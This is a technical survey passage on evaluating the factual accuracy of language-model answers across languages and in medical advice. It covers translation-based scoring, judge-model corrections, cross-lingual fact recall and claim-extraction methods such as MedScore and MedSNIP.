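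A Telugu dataset shows how much correction machine translations can need. In *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu*, Chikkala, Vykopal and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate 5,006 English claims, along with their explanations and question-answer pairs. Three native speakers then made 31,465 edits, or about six for each claim and its accompanying text.

Good evidence also reduced the need to translate back into English. Without retrieved evidence, Llama 3 70B had an F1 score of 80.2 on the English claims and 43.0 on the Telugu ones. With relevant text from the supporting web pages, the scores were 86.1 and 80.5. But two other retrieval systems lowered the model's English score and hardly changed its Telugu score, so the quality of the evidence mattered more than whether the model had any.

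### Adjusting the judge instead of the text

Researchers can also keep the text in its original language and correct how the judge model processes it. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same 1,500 claims in eight languages and asked for a verdict from memory. The smallest, Llama-3B, had a ROC-AUC of 85.7% in English but 52.3% in Arabic, where guessing would score 50%. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached 87.1% in Arabic, which shows that the model had encoded much of the information needed to tell true claims from false ones but didn't use it in its answer.

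Their method, RoSh, shifts and rotates the activity for a language so that it lines up with the activity for the same claims in English:

corrected activity = (**h** − **m**) × **R** + **e**

Here **h** is a vector of the model's activity for one claim, **m** and **e** are the average vectors for the other language and for English, and **R** is the rotation that best matches paired claims. The researchers calculated the averages and the rotation from 750 claims and tested the method on the other 750. Llama-3B's result in Arabic rose to 84.1%, and across all models the gap between English and the other languages shrank by 75% on average.

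The correction avoids translating each new answer, but it needs access to the model's internal activity and the same set of claims in each language. The test gave the judge no reference source, so it doesn't show whether the correction would help a judge read source passages.

### When to use each design

Translating the whole answer makes the most sense for comparing averages across languages when every subject has a detailed English article. It also suits small judge models that handle the original language poorly. The translator should get the whole answer at once, and someone who reads both languages should check a sample of the translations for changes to names, gender and dates.

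Translating only the claims has the least direct evidence to support it. It can work when a strong extractor is available in the original language and the best source is in English, as with an internationally known scientist. Each claim needs the person's full name before translation. Keeping each original claim next to its translation lets native speakers see whether extraction or translation caused an error.

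Translating the reference source is better when a local subject has a good article only in the original language and the available judge is weak in that language. If the retriever is also weak in it, the translation has to come before the search. Newer retrievers may make translating before the search unnecessary. In *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025), a multilingual embedding model searching original texts did better than English models searching translations.

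It is better to check an answer without translating it when the judge works well in the original language and the source in that language is good, especially if the answer depends on local terms or careful wording. Vu and colleagues' results with GPT-4 support this for long answers, and the tests on public claims suggest the same for larger or specially trained models.

For languages with very little training data, neither approach is reliable by default. In *Cross-Examination Framework* (2026), direct checks of translated text were so unstable in three such languages that the method used a round trip through English instead. But in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), a judge's ratings of Zulu answers changed somewhat after the answers were translated into English, while ratings for better-resourced languages mostly stayed the same. That test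 measured opinions, not factuality, but its design is easy to copy. A researcher can score a sample of answers both ways, then ask native speakers to label the claims where the verdicts differ and some where they agree, since both methods can make the same mistake.

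## What a score gap between languages means

A model can score lower in Bengali than in English for three reasons. It may have less knowledge to draw on in Bengali, or fail to retrieve facts that it can state in English. Its Bengali answers may contain fewer facts, even if nearly all of them are true. Or the scoring pipeline may be less accurate in Bengali because of a limited reference source, poor translation or a weak judge.

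A model's factual precision falls when it invents details it can't recall, but not when it leaves them out. Leaving them out may even raise precision, because the remaining claims are the ones the model is most likely to get right. A single precision score therefore can't show which of the three reasons applies.

### National leaders in nine languages

Shafayat and colleagues used Multi-FAct to score biographies of the people who led each country in 2015. They chose national leaders because most languages have some text about them. The pipeline checks everything in English, so all the languages shared one reference source. The table gives factual precision for four of the eight models and seven of the nine languages.

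| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Spanish | 57% | 63% | 59% | 70% |
| Swahili | 59% | 62% | 65% | 62% |
| Bengali | 12% | 58% | 58% | 36% |
| Arabic | 24% | 53% | 51% | 45% |
| Chinese | 40% | 49% | 53% | 43% |
| Korean | 18% | 48% | 52% | 45% |

The amount of text online in each language doesn't explain this order, since Swahili has far less than Chinese but scored higher with all four models. Shafayat and colleagues conclude that English has a consistent advantage in accuracy, yet GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better in Spanish, German and Swahili than in English. English has a clearer advantage in the number of correct facts, because most of the models wrote much longer biographies in English.

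Some of the gaps must come from the models. The same pipeline scored all three models, but the gap between English and Bengali was 45 points for GPT-3.5, 34 for Claude 3 Opus and zero for GPT-4o. A fault in translating or checking Bengali would have affected all three. Badly written Bengali may be harder to translate, but that is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap.

Small gaps are harder to interpret. The next table shows GPT-4 Turbo's averages corrected for the errors the pipeline made on translated biographies with human labels.

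| Language | Reported score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 61.5% | 60.1% |
| Bengali | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| Chinese | 48.7% | 52.7% |

The Bengali gap disappears, and the Chinese gap shrinks from 12.8 to 7.4 points. The correction is rough because the errors come from biographies of other people that were originally in English. Even so, a gap of 3 or 4 points in this pipeline could come entirely from the measurement.

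Chinese scores also varied more between leaders, with a standard deviation of 23 points compared with 9 in English. The low Chinese average may therefore reflect some very bad biographies more than a small loss of accuracy in all of them. The leader's continent mattered less than the language. GPT-4 Turbo's English averages ranged only from 60.7% to 63.2% across continents, and the widest range in any language was 7.4 points, in Arabic.

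### The same biographies checked in two ways

Chataigner and colleagues chose 485 people who had Wikipedia pages in all 19 languages studied. Six open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2 and Aya 23 families wrote three biographies of each person in each language, in response to differently worded requests. The researchers discarded texts that were in the wrong language or had too few distinct words. Mistral 7B then extracted and judged the claims.

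The table gives the average scores for three set-ups. The first two score the same answers.

| Languages | Asked in the language, checked against its own Wikipedia | Asked in the language, translated and checked against English Wikipedia | Asked in English, translated and checked against English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.3% | 71.8% | 73.7% |
| High-resource | 58.5% | 69.3% | 70.2% |
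| Medium-resource | 47.8% | 61.3% | 64.7% |
| Low-resource | 44.4% | 47.6% | 56.9% |

Changing only the check cut the gap between English and the medium-resource languages from 22.5 points to 10.5, and the gap between English and the other high-resource languages from 11.8 to 2.5. Most of the gap in these two groups therefore came from the reference source or the judge. In the low-resource languages, which include Bengali, Tamil and Swahili, the gap hardly changed, from 25.9 points to 24.2. This suggests the answers were worse, although poor translation could also have lowered the scores.

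Asking in English for biographies written in low-resource languages raised the average score from 47.6% to 56.9%. The English requests may have helped the models retrieve more facts. But the models also wrote in the wrong language more often, and the researchers discarded those texts, so the two averages cover different sets of answers. Very few Malay and Javanese texts remained in any set-up.

Two other choices probably widened the gaps. The 485 people were disproportionately American citizens and English speakers, so the models' training data probably contained more about them in English. The scoring formula included FActScore's penalty for answers with few claims, which lowers scores in languages in which models write little.

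### Correcting for detector errors in 30 languages

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, estimated how much of a model's text is false or unsupported without splitting it into claims. They trained a detector that reads an answer next to a Wikipedia article and marks each token as hallucinated or not. Because the detector makes more mistakes in some languages than in others, they corrected its counts:

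estimated rate = (precision × flagged tokens) ÷ (recall × all tokens)

Here, precision is the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. Suppose it flags 80 of 1,000 tokens, with 75% precision and 60% recall. About 60 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. Since these are only 60% of all the hallucinated tokens, the estimated total is 100, or 10% of all tokens.

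GPT-4 wrote answers in each language and inserted errors at known places so that precision and recall could be measured. People also labelled the errors in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Eleven open models with up to 9 billion parameters then answered 51,133 questions based on Wikipedia articles in the 30 languages.

Average hallucination rates ranged from about 7% to 12% across models. The researchers expected higher rates in languages with less training text, but they found no correlation with the amount of web text or the number of Wikipedia articles. Sindhi, with about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate (5.8%), and Hebrew had the highest (16.8%). Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled well, and those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total but not a larger share.

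The correction accounts for most of the difference between Hebrew and Sindhi. The detector's recall in Hebrew was 33%, so the formula multiplied the detector's count by 2.5, compared with 1.2 in Sindhi. Dividing the corrected estimates by these factors shows that the detector flagged about 6.7% of the Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of the Sindhi ones. If GPT-4's inserted errors were unusually hard to detect in Hebrew, the Hebrew estimate for real answers is too high.

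Comparing GPT-4's labels with human labels gives an idea of how large such errors can be. The human labels lower the German rate by about a quarter and raise the Arabic rate by about a ninth. Across the five languages and three models, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83. That is high enough to look for broad patterns, but not to rank two languages with similar rates.

The questions also came from different articles in each language, so the Sindhi ones may have been easier. The researchers left out languages that GPT-4 wrote badly, such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil, which might have shown the clearest link with resource level. The study is therefore evidence that resource level predicts little among the languages it covers, but weaker evidence that the same is true of other languages.

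*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) takes a similar approach, using artificial errors in 215 languages and detectors trained for 30 European ones. Detectors like these need testing on real errors in each language before their hallucination rates can be compared across languages.

### Keeping the subject and the measurement the same

Comparing languages fairly also requires asking about similar subjects. Vu and colleagues used a different list of people for each language, whereas Multi-FAct and the 19-language study used the same people in every language. But someone who is famous in one language may be obscure in another.

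The RiDiC dataset by Braslavski and colleagues helps researchers control for popularity. It contains 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models at different levels of popularity, with material from English and Chinese Wikipedia. A researcher can check, for example, whether the score gap between the languages is the same for well-known and obscure rivers. If the gap appears only for obscure rivers, the average gap over a mixed list would depend on how many obscure rivers the list contained.

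Even when a study controls for popularity, its reference source or judge may be better in one language than in the other. For example, Braslavski and colleagues' pipeline scored labelled English biographies too low after they were translated into Chinese. Other designs keep more of the measurement constant.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Each language checked against its own Wikipedia | The software | Coverage, extraction, retrieval and judging |
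| All answers translated and checked against English Wikipedia | The source, extractor and judge | Translation quality, and how well the source covers each answer |
| One labelled text translated into several languages | The facts and their true labels | Translation and the pipeline, which are what this test measures |
| Two models answering in the same language | The subjects and the whole pipeline | How the pipeline handles longer or more accurate answers |
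| The same short questions with known answers | The facts, with no need to extract claims | Translation of the questions, and the judge's reading of each language |

For long answers, the most informative design combines several of these designs. A researcher can ask two models about the same people in both languages, and also run a labelled text in each language through the pipeline. The labelled text shows how large the measurement error is, and the difference between the two models' gaps shows how much of the gap depends on the model.

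### How the number of claims changes the gap

In Vu and colleagues' full set of biographies, GPT-4 made an average of 81.4 claims per biography in Spanish and 46.4 in Bengali. Its precision against Wikipedia in the same language was 86.8% in Spanish and 74.5% in Bengali. The Bengali figure is higher than the 61.2% that human raters gave the smaller set of 32 subjects, which shows how much the choice of subjects matters.

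F1@K combines precision with how close an answer comes to a target number of supported claims. The table uses a target of 64.

| Measure | Spanish | Bengali | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per biography | 81.4 | 46.4 | 35.0 |
| Precision | 86.8% | 74.5% | 12.3 points |
| Supported claims | 70.7 | 34.6 | 36.1 |
| Recall, with a target of 64 | 100% | 54.0% | 46.0 points |
| F1@64 | 92.9% | 62.6% | 30.3 points |

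Counting length increases the gap from about 12 points to about 30, but the result depends on the target number of claims. With VeriScore's target of 26 claims for biographies, both languages have a recall of 100% and the gap is only 7.5 points. A researcher who wants to compare how much information models provide should report the number of supported claims as well as the combined score.

These figures only illustrate the effect, because the calculation multiplies averages instead of scoring each biography. For example, two biographies with 34 and 94 supported claims average 64. Recall calculated from that average would be 100%, but the average of their individual recalls is 77%, because the extra claims in one don't make up for the missing claims in the other.

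The size of a claim also varies with the language and the pipeline. In the 19-language study by Chataigner and colleagues, the same answers in low-resource languages averaged 53 claims when Mistral processed them in the original language and 34 after translation into English. English answers, which needed no translation, still averaged 103 claims in one set-up and 82 in the other. If an extractor splits Spanish sentences more finely than Bengali ones, the Spanish answers will seem to contain more information than they do.

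Thin sources lower both precision and recall, the two parts of F1. People who checked the smaller set against the whole web found precision of 97.3% in Spanish and 97.5% in Bengali. With those figures, F1@64 is 98.6% in Spanish and 82.0% in Bengali. The remaining gap of almost 17 points comes entirely from the length of the answers.

### Different answers to the same question

Two answers can get the same factuality score and still give readers different information. To measure this, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, asked 12 models 150 factual questions in English and 30 other languages, on subjects such as chemistry and African history. They translated the non-English answers into English and used the same model's English answer as the reference source.

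The information-consistency score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as in F1. Precision is the share of claims in the translated answer that the English answer supports. Recall is the share of claims in the English answer that the translated answer supports.

Suppose a model's English answer about Ruth Pellworth has eight claims and its Bengali answer has four, three of which match claims in the English one. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/8 and the score is 0.50. If both answers give the wrong graduation year, that claim counts as a match. If the Bengali answer correctly adds that she won a medal, the extra fact lowers the score.

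| Model | Average of 30 languages | Romance languages | Dravidian languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Gupta and colleagues translated English answers into ten languages and back to see how much translation lowers the score. The scores were between 0.86 and 0.94, so translation alone can't explain the low results for the Llama models. But this check compared each answer only with its own back-translation. Two separate English answers to the same question would also differ, and the check didn't measure by how much. GPT-4o's score of 0.68 may therefore reflect a good deal of this ordinary variation.

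In *ECLEKTIC*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model can use a fact it learned in another language. They made 384 questions from articles that existed in only one of 12 Wikipedia editions, and translated each question into the other languages. For example, only the German edition had an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The models had to answer without looking anything up.

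The overall score is the share of cases in which a model answered correctly in both the article's language and the question's language. The transfer score counts only facts that the model got right in the article's language, so it separates failure to recall a fact in another language from missing knowledge. Gemini 2.0 Pro had an overall score of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score shows that the model got about 64% of the facts right in the article's language.

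Transfer was easier between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred all the facts it had learned in German to Indonesian, but only 23.5% of those it had learned in Portuguese to Japanese. Transfer also depended on direction, and the model averaged 78.6% from Hindi to other languages but 59.6% from other languages to Hindi. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models kept learning more facts, but transfer improved little beyond 14 billion parameters.

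The smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash had a transfer score of 62.3% without hints. The score rose to 70.0% when a hint named the source language, and to 75.8% when it gave the article's title in that language. When given the article itself, still in another language, the model scored 96.0%. It could read the evidence and answer the question, so it had failed mostly because it did not recall the facts.

The test assumes that if a Wikipedia article is missing in a language, the model's training data included little about the fact in that language. This is reasonable but impossible to check for models with secret training data. Each question also covers only one fact, whereas in a long answer a model can leave out a fact it can't recall, so the answer may be shorter instead of containing a wrong claim.

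### Recalling more facts by switching languages

If a model has learned a fact in another language, switching to that language may help it answer. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prompts alone, without changing the models or letting them search. The table gives one set of results on the ECLeKTic questions.

| How the model answered | Correct answers |
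|---|---|
| Directly, in the language of the question | 38.4% |
| After reasoning in the language of the question | 44.6% |
| After translating the question into English | 47.6% |
| After working out where the fact came from and choosing a language | 53.1% |
| Thirteen attempts in the language of the question, then a choice among them | 50.6% |
| Thirteen attempts with a chosen language, then a choice among them | 59.3% |

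One question, written in Italian, was where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had studied. The model named the University of Buenos Aires when it worked through English, but correctly named the National University of La Plata when it chose Spanish.

At least one of the 13 attempts with a chosen language was right for 81.7% of the questions, but the model often failed to identify the right one. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since 13 attempts in the question's language included a right answer for 71.6% of the questions. A wrong or missing fact in a Bengali biography is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned it.

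### Separating agreement from accuracy

More accurate models automatically agree with themselves more often, because two correct answers to the same question usually match. Diskind and colleagues calculated how much of a rise in consistency this explains. They sorted pairs of answers in different languages into those with two correct answers, one correct answer or none. Then they asked how often pairs would agree if accuracy improved but agreement within each group stayed the same:

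expected consistency = sum over the three groups of (old agreement rate in the group × new share of pairs in the group)

On Wikidata facts in 13 languages, combining a model's attempts in many languages raised consistency from 49.8% to 74.1%. Better accuracy alone would have raised consistency to 68.1%, so accuracy explains about three quarters of the gain. The other 6 points probably came mostly from pairs of wrong answers that now matched, which makes the model more predictable but not more factual.

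von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, tried to train consistency into two models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo 2, which learned mostly from English text, and the more multilingual Qwen 2.5. Their dataset has 58,807 facts, each as a multiple-choice question in 12 languages. They compared four training methods:

- Supervised training teaches the model the correct answer in each language.
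- DCO makes the probabilities of the answers more alike across languages.
- CM-Align uses the model's English answers as a guide for the other languages.
- Their version of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards each correct answer and adds a bonus when all 12 are correct.

The table gives the starting scores and the change in percentage points after training. "All 12 correct" is the share of facts that a model got right in every language. "Free recall" is accuracy on a separate test without answer options, in seven of the training languages.

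| Training | OLMo 2: all 12 correct | OLMo 2: free recall | Qwen 2.5: all 12 correct | Qwen 2.5: free recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 24.6% | 5.3% | 47.7% |
| Supervised | +0.1 | +1.3 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +4.7 | +6.3 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +2.6 | +11.8 | +1.6 | +5.6 |
| GRPO | +0.2 | +8.4 | +2.4 | +9.4 |

No method was best at everything. DCO improved consistency most on the multiple-choice questions, but it didn't help Qwen with free recall, where the model must produce facts without options. It also raised the share of facts for which OLMo gave the same wrong answer in all 12 languages, from 1.5% to 4.1%. Free recall is more relevant to long answers because a model writing a biography has no options to choose from. CM-Align improved free recall most for OLMo, and GRPO improved it most for Qwen.

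Some questions have more than one right answer, and the language of the prompt can affect which one a model gives. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, studied facts such as the nationality of people with two citizenships. He asked four models each question 20 times in six languages and measured how much the distributions of answers differed between languages, with 0 meaning no difference. The average difference was 0.13 for questions about capitals and 0.41 for questions about occupations.

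Manev then tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The simplest method was to tell the model to take the perspective of someone from the relevant country. In another, activation steering, he added a vector to the model's internal activity while it wrote. He also trained adapters, which are small add-ons to the model, to prefer the other language's answers.

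The perspective prompt and steering each brought the English answers closer to the target language in eight of nine tests, and both kinds of adapter did in all nine. Manev still judged the prompt best overall because its effects carried over better to other questions and it posed less risk of damaging the model's knowledge. His measure tracks similarity to the other language, not truth. If a scientist has both German and American citizenship, changing the English answer from "American" to "German" makes the answers in the two languages agree, though both were already correct.

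## Conditions, hedges and reasoning lost when an answer is split

Medical advice is harder to split into atomic claims than a biography. A treatment may work only for some patients, the evidence for it may be weak, and the reason for recommending it may matter as much as the recommendation. Splitting such advice into short claims can change its meaning, even in English.

### What splitting does to "if", "may" and "because"

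Someone who says "if A, then B" is not claiming that A is true or that B is true. The sentence "If you have a peanut allergy, peanuts may cause a life-threatening reaction" is correct, but a careless extractor could split it into "You have a peanut allergy" and "Peanuts cause a life-threatening reaction". A scorer could not confirm the first claim in any reference work, and the second is wrong for most people, so the sentence's factual precision drops from 100% to 0%.

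Dropping a condition can also hide a mistake. "If you have a cold, antibiotics will help you recover" is false, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Without the condition, the claim becomes "Antibiotics help people recover", and a judge would find plenty of medical text to support it.

Both splits fail the information test that Pommeret and colleagues use. If A and B are each true in half of all situations, independently, "if A, then B" is false only in the quarter where A is true and B isn't, so it contains about 0.4 bits of information, while B alone contains 1 bit. Deleting a hedge also adds information, because "This drug may reduce pain" is true in more situations than "This drug reduces pain".

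Splitting "A because B" into A and B adds nothing, so it passes the information test, but it loses the claim that B explains A. "Antibiotics don't cure colds because many bacteria are resistant to them" would get a factual precision of 100%, since both extracted claims are true, even though the explanation is wrong. A patient who believed the explanation might ask for a newer antibiotic.

### A bad split and a good one

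Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, studied these problems in answers to patients. They took 300 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply, and had a Llama 3.1 model rewrite each doctor's reply in plainer, more sympathetic language.

A patient had asked for some tests without naming them. According to the rewritten answer, if the tests are rare or uncommon, the doctor may suggest a specialist who knows such tests and their results better. GPT-4o-mini produced the bad split in the table with FActScore's prompt. The good split is a worked example from the MedScore prompt, which the researchers prepared with GPT-4o and checked by hand. The verdicts are those a careful reader would reach from the doctor's original reply. That reply recommended a specialist for rare or uncommon tests because a family doctor might not feel comfortable ordering or interpreting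 them.

| Split | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | The tests are rare | Unsupported |
| Bad | The tests are uncommon | Unsupported |
| Bad | They may recommend that you see a specialist | Supported |
| Good | If the tests are rare or uncommon, seeing a specialist is helpful | Supported |
| Good | The specialist is more familiar with rare or uncommon types of tests | Supported |
| Good | The specialist is more familiar with the results of rare or uncommon tests | Supported |

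The same sentence, checked against the same source, scores 33% with the bad split and 100% with the good one. The one claim that passes in the bad split has also lost its condition, and a judge searching medical literature couldn't tell who "they" are. The good split is also flawed, because it turns a statement that the doctor might recommend a specialist into a claim that seeing one is helpful.

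### MedScore's list of bad claims

Huang and colleagues sorted the faults they found into seven types. A single claim can have several.

| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | The claim concerns this patient's own experience or offers sympathy | "I spoke to your doctor" |
| Hallucinated | The claim adds to the sentence or distorts it | "The tests are rare" |
| Incomplete | A condition or other qualifier is missing | People "may still be able to conceive", from a sentence about people with low fertility |
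| Incorrectly structured | The claim is an instruction, or a medical fact buried in a report of what someone said | "Keep the splint on" |
| Context-dependent | A reader needs the surrounding text to know what the claim refers to | A claim about "these exercises" |
| Redundant | The claim repeats another one with small changes | "Don't worry too much", next to a fuller version |
| Omitted | A medical fact in the answer produces no claim | An answer with useful advice and an empty claim list |

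The MedScore prompt has instructions that address most of these faults. The extractor must keep each fact together with its conditions, leave out personal stories, and replace vague or overly specific references. For example, "your partner" becomes people with the partner's condition. The extractor receives the whole answer along with the sentence to be split, and the prompt includes eight worked examples. When a sentence has nothing to check, the extractor returns "No verifiable claim".

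The prompt also has the extractor turn advice into statements. "Start with small steps" is neither true nor false, so the extractor writes that starting with small steps is helpful. This statement can be checked, but it adds a claim about results that the answer did not state.

The worked examples don't always follow the prompt's rules. In one, a doctor advises a patient to become more active once the soreness starts to subside. One of the extracted claims keeps that condition, but another, "People with soreness should start with small steps", drops it and would apply even while the soreness is at its worst. Models tend to imitate such examples, so the same inconsistency may appear when they split other answers.

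### Invalid claims and omitted ones

Huang and colleagues compared their prompt with two earlier extractors on the 300 rewritten answers. They then hand-labelled the claims from three randomly chosen answers.

| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Answers with no claims | 0% | 0% | 14.67% |
| Claims in the hand check | 75 | 39 | 10 |
| Valid claims | 14 (18.7%) | 28 (71.8%) | 9 (90%) |
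| Incomplete claims | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Context-dependent claims | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Unverifiable claims | 21 | 6 | 0 |

VeriScore had the highest share of valid claims but extracted the fewest valid claims overall. MedScore extracted about three times as many from the same three answers, so VeriScore left most of the checkable content unchecked.

Three answers are too few to give reliable percentages, and two of the paper's authors labelled the claims themselves. The researchers had also developed their prompt on this dataset. Part of the difference may come from the models, because VeriScore used its own trained version of Mistral while the other two prompts ran on GPT-4o-mini. The average claim counts are more reliable because they cover all 300 answers.

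Invalid claims distort a score differently from omissions. If a judge accepted every valid claim and rejected every invalid one, an answer with no mistakes would score 18.7% with claims extracted by FActScore and 71.8% with those extracted by MedScore. Real judges also accept some invalid claims. Huang and colleagues found that when claims had become too general, they often matched many medical passages, so the judge labelled them true. When GPT-4o judged the claims from its own knowledge, the average score was 32% with FActScore's extractor and 70% with MedScore's.

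Omissions are harder to notice. Dangerous advice can't lower the score if the extractor never turns it into a claim. VeriScore extracted no claims to check from 44 of the 300 answers, and the researchers left those answers out of its average.

Informal writing makes the trade-off sharper. PUMA is a collection of health answers that ordinary users posted on Yahoo! Answers. One person asked for the quickest way to lose weight. The reply mentioned starving and laxatives, advised against them, and added that quick weight loss is never healthy. FActScore's prompt produced nine claims, including "There is a recommendation being discussed". MedScore produced three, including "Quick weight loss is not healthy", and VeriScore produced none. Across PUMA, VeriScore returned no claims for 53.69% of the answers and MedScore for 10.09%. Some of those answers had nothing to check, such as one that consisted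 of the word "powder".

The PUMA dataset also marks which passages give causes, suggestions or information. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check what share of extracted claims followed from those passages. The average was 82.2% for VeriScore, 65.1% for MedScore and 60.1% for FActScore. They then gave an extractor a score of −1 whenever it returned nothing for an answer that contained such a passage. VeriScore fell to 47.5% and MedScore to 63.4%, while FActScore stayed the same. MedScore ranks first only because of this penalty, and the size of the penalty is a judgement about how much an omission matters.

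Cleaning up the claims afterwards didn't resolve the trade-off. Core, a filter that removes unfaithful and repeated claims, cut MedScore's claims in the hand check from 39 to 26. The valid share rose only from 71.8% to 73.1%, because the filter also discarded nine of the 28 valid claims. DnDScore's method of adding context after the split worked badly too. It expanded "Your doctor emphasized something" to identify the doctor, but the claim still had no medical content.

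Any extractor for medical answers therefore needs two checks before anyone trusts its scores: how many of its claims are valid, and how much of the answer they cover. VeriScore would look excellent on validity alone, and FActScore would look thorough on a simple count of claims.

### Keeping connected clauses together

Another repair is to check larger pieces of text. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) groups clauses whose truth depends on one another into snippets, and a judge checks each snippet as one unit. "Antibiotics don't cure colds because many bacteria are resistant to them" would be one snippet, so the judge could reject the explanation.

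Their benchmark contains 276 model answers, about half to short consumer questions and half to long exam-style cases. Physicians had already labelled the 5,755 atomic claims in these answers true or false. Six annotators with a background in biomedical language processing grouped the claims into 2,524 snippets. For each claim, they asked whether someone could check its medical correctness by reading it alone. If not, they merged it with the claims that supplied the missing context.

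They sorted the snippets into six patterns, three that call for merging and three that call for keeping a claim separate.

| Pattern | Example | Decision | Snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: list about one subject | Age, weight and general health all affect a safe dose of ibuprofen | Merge | 1,008 |
| B: causal or conditional chain | A negative hepatitis A antibody test may not rule out a past infection, because the antibodies can become undetectable | Merge | 225 |
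| C: conclusion and its reasons | A recommended drug, followed by "Option B is the correct answer" | Merge | 321 |
| D: standalone fact | A platelet count of 119,000 per cubic millimetre is normal (false) | Keep separate | 617 |
| E: change of topic | A drug's ingredients, then the risk of an overdose | Keep separate | 39 |
| F: different facts about one subject | Two independent facts about the same drug | Keep separate | 314 |

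Each snippet has one label for whether it is correct in general and another for whether it is correct for the patient in the question. Recommending ibuprofen for back pain may be reasonable in general but wrong for someone with a stomach ulcer. The two labels differ for 124 snippets, or 4.9%. A judge that never sees the question could not catch such errors.

Iqbal and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how well judges found false statements. The score combines the share of rejected units that are false with the share of false units that the judge rejects. A judge that accepted every unit would score 0.

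The next table gives the results for judges that saw one claim or snippet at a time and had no reference source. GPT-5.4 made the automatic snippets either by extracting claims and then grouping them or by writing them directly from the sentences.

| Judge | Atomic claims | Human snippets | Automatic, grouped from claims | Automatic, written directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.321 | 0.431 | 0.429 | 0.418 |
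| GPT-4o | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.301 | 0.317 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.340 | 0.389 | 0.350 | 0.377 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.330 | 0.366 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.235 | 0.280 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.238 | 0.278 | 0.201 | 0.212 |

Every judge did better with human snippets than with atomic claims, and GPT-5.4 improved most. Even GPT-5.4's best score was low, so it missed many false statements or rejected many true ones.

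GPT-5.4 kept nearly all of its gain when snippets were made by automatically grouping claims, but four of the five weaker judges scored lower on these snippets than on atomic claims. Three of the five also scored lower on snippets written directly. Only Llama 3.3 70B's losses were statistically clear. The grouping method put about 3.4 claims in each snippet, compared with 2.3 when people grouped them, and weaker judges may struggle to check several connected statements at once.

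Snippets also help only when an answer has connections to preserve. Answers in the main benchmark typically have 11 sentences, while those in MedHallu typically have one sentence of 29 words. With GPT-5.4 as the judge and snippets grouped from claims, the gain was 0.026 on MedHallu and zero on HealthFC, a set of short health claims.

### Other explanations for the gain

Some of the improvement comes from clearer wording. Annotators rewrote each snippet to make sense alone, for example by replacing "the patient" with the person's age and sex. Iqbal and colleagues tested the effect of wording by rewriting individual claims the same way without merging them. Rewriting alone produced 94% of the gain for claims that the annotators had kept separate, but only 26% for those they had merged and 25% for causal and conditional chains. This is the best evidence that keeping clauses together helps.

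Another part of the gain may come from the higher share of false units among snippets. One wrong clause can make a whole snippet false, and in the exam-style cases 14.6% of snippets are false, compared with 10.0% of claims. A judge that rejects 60% of false units and 15% of true ones would have an F1 of 0.41 when 10.0% of the units are false and 0.48 when 14.6% are, without being any better at judging.

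The annotators could also see the physicians' labels while they grouped the claims, and they were instructed to keep an isolated false claim apart from the true claims around it. That makes the false claim easier to find, but an automatic system couldn't group claims this way because it doesn't know which ones are false. GPT-5.4's results with automatic snippets suggest that this grouping isn't the main reason for its gain.

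However, the test of automatic snippets left out those that mixed true and false claims, which were 196 of the 1,578 snippets grouped from claims and 379 of the 2,132 written directly. Merging is riskiest in these cases, because the judge has to spot one false clause among true ones. Two other ways of labelling the mixed snippets gave the same direction of change for 11 of the 12 combinations of judge and method, so the omission probably doesn't explain the overall pattern.

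A simpler fix is to keep the atomic claims and also give the judge the question and the full answer. Iqbal and colleagues tried this, telling the judge to use the answer only to interpret the claim, not as evidence for it. The table covers the 180 answers in the largest part of the benchmark.

| Judge | What it reads | Atomic claims | Human snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | The claim or snippet alone | 0.302 | 0.433 |
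| GPT-5.4 | The same, with the question and full answer | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4o | The claim or snippet alone | 0.328 | 0.416 |
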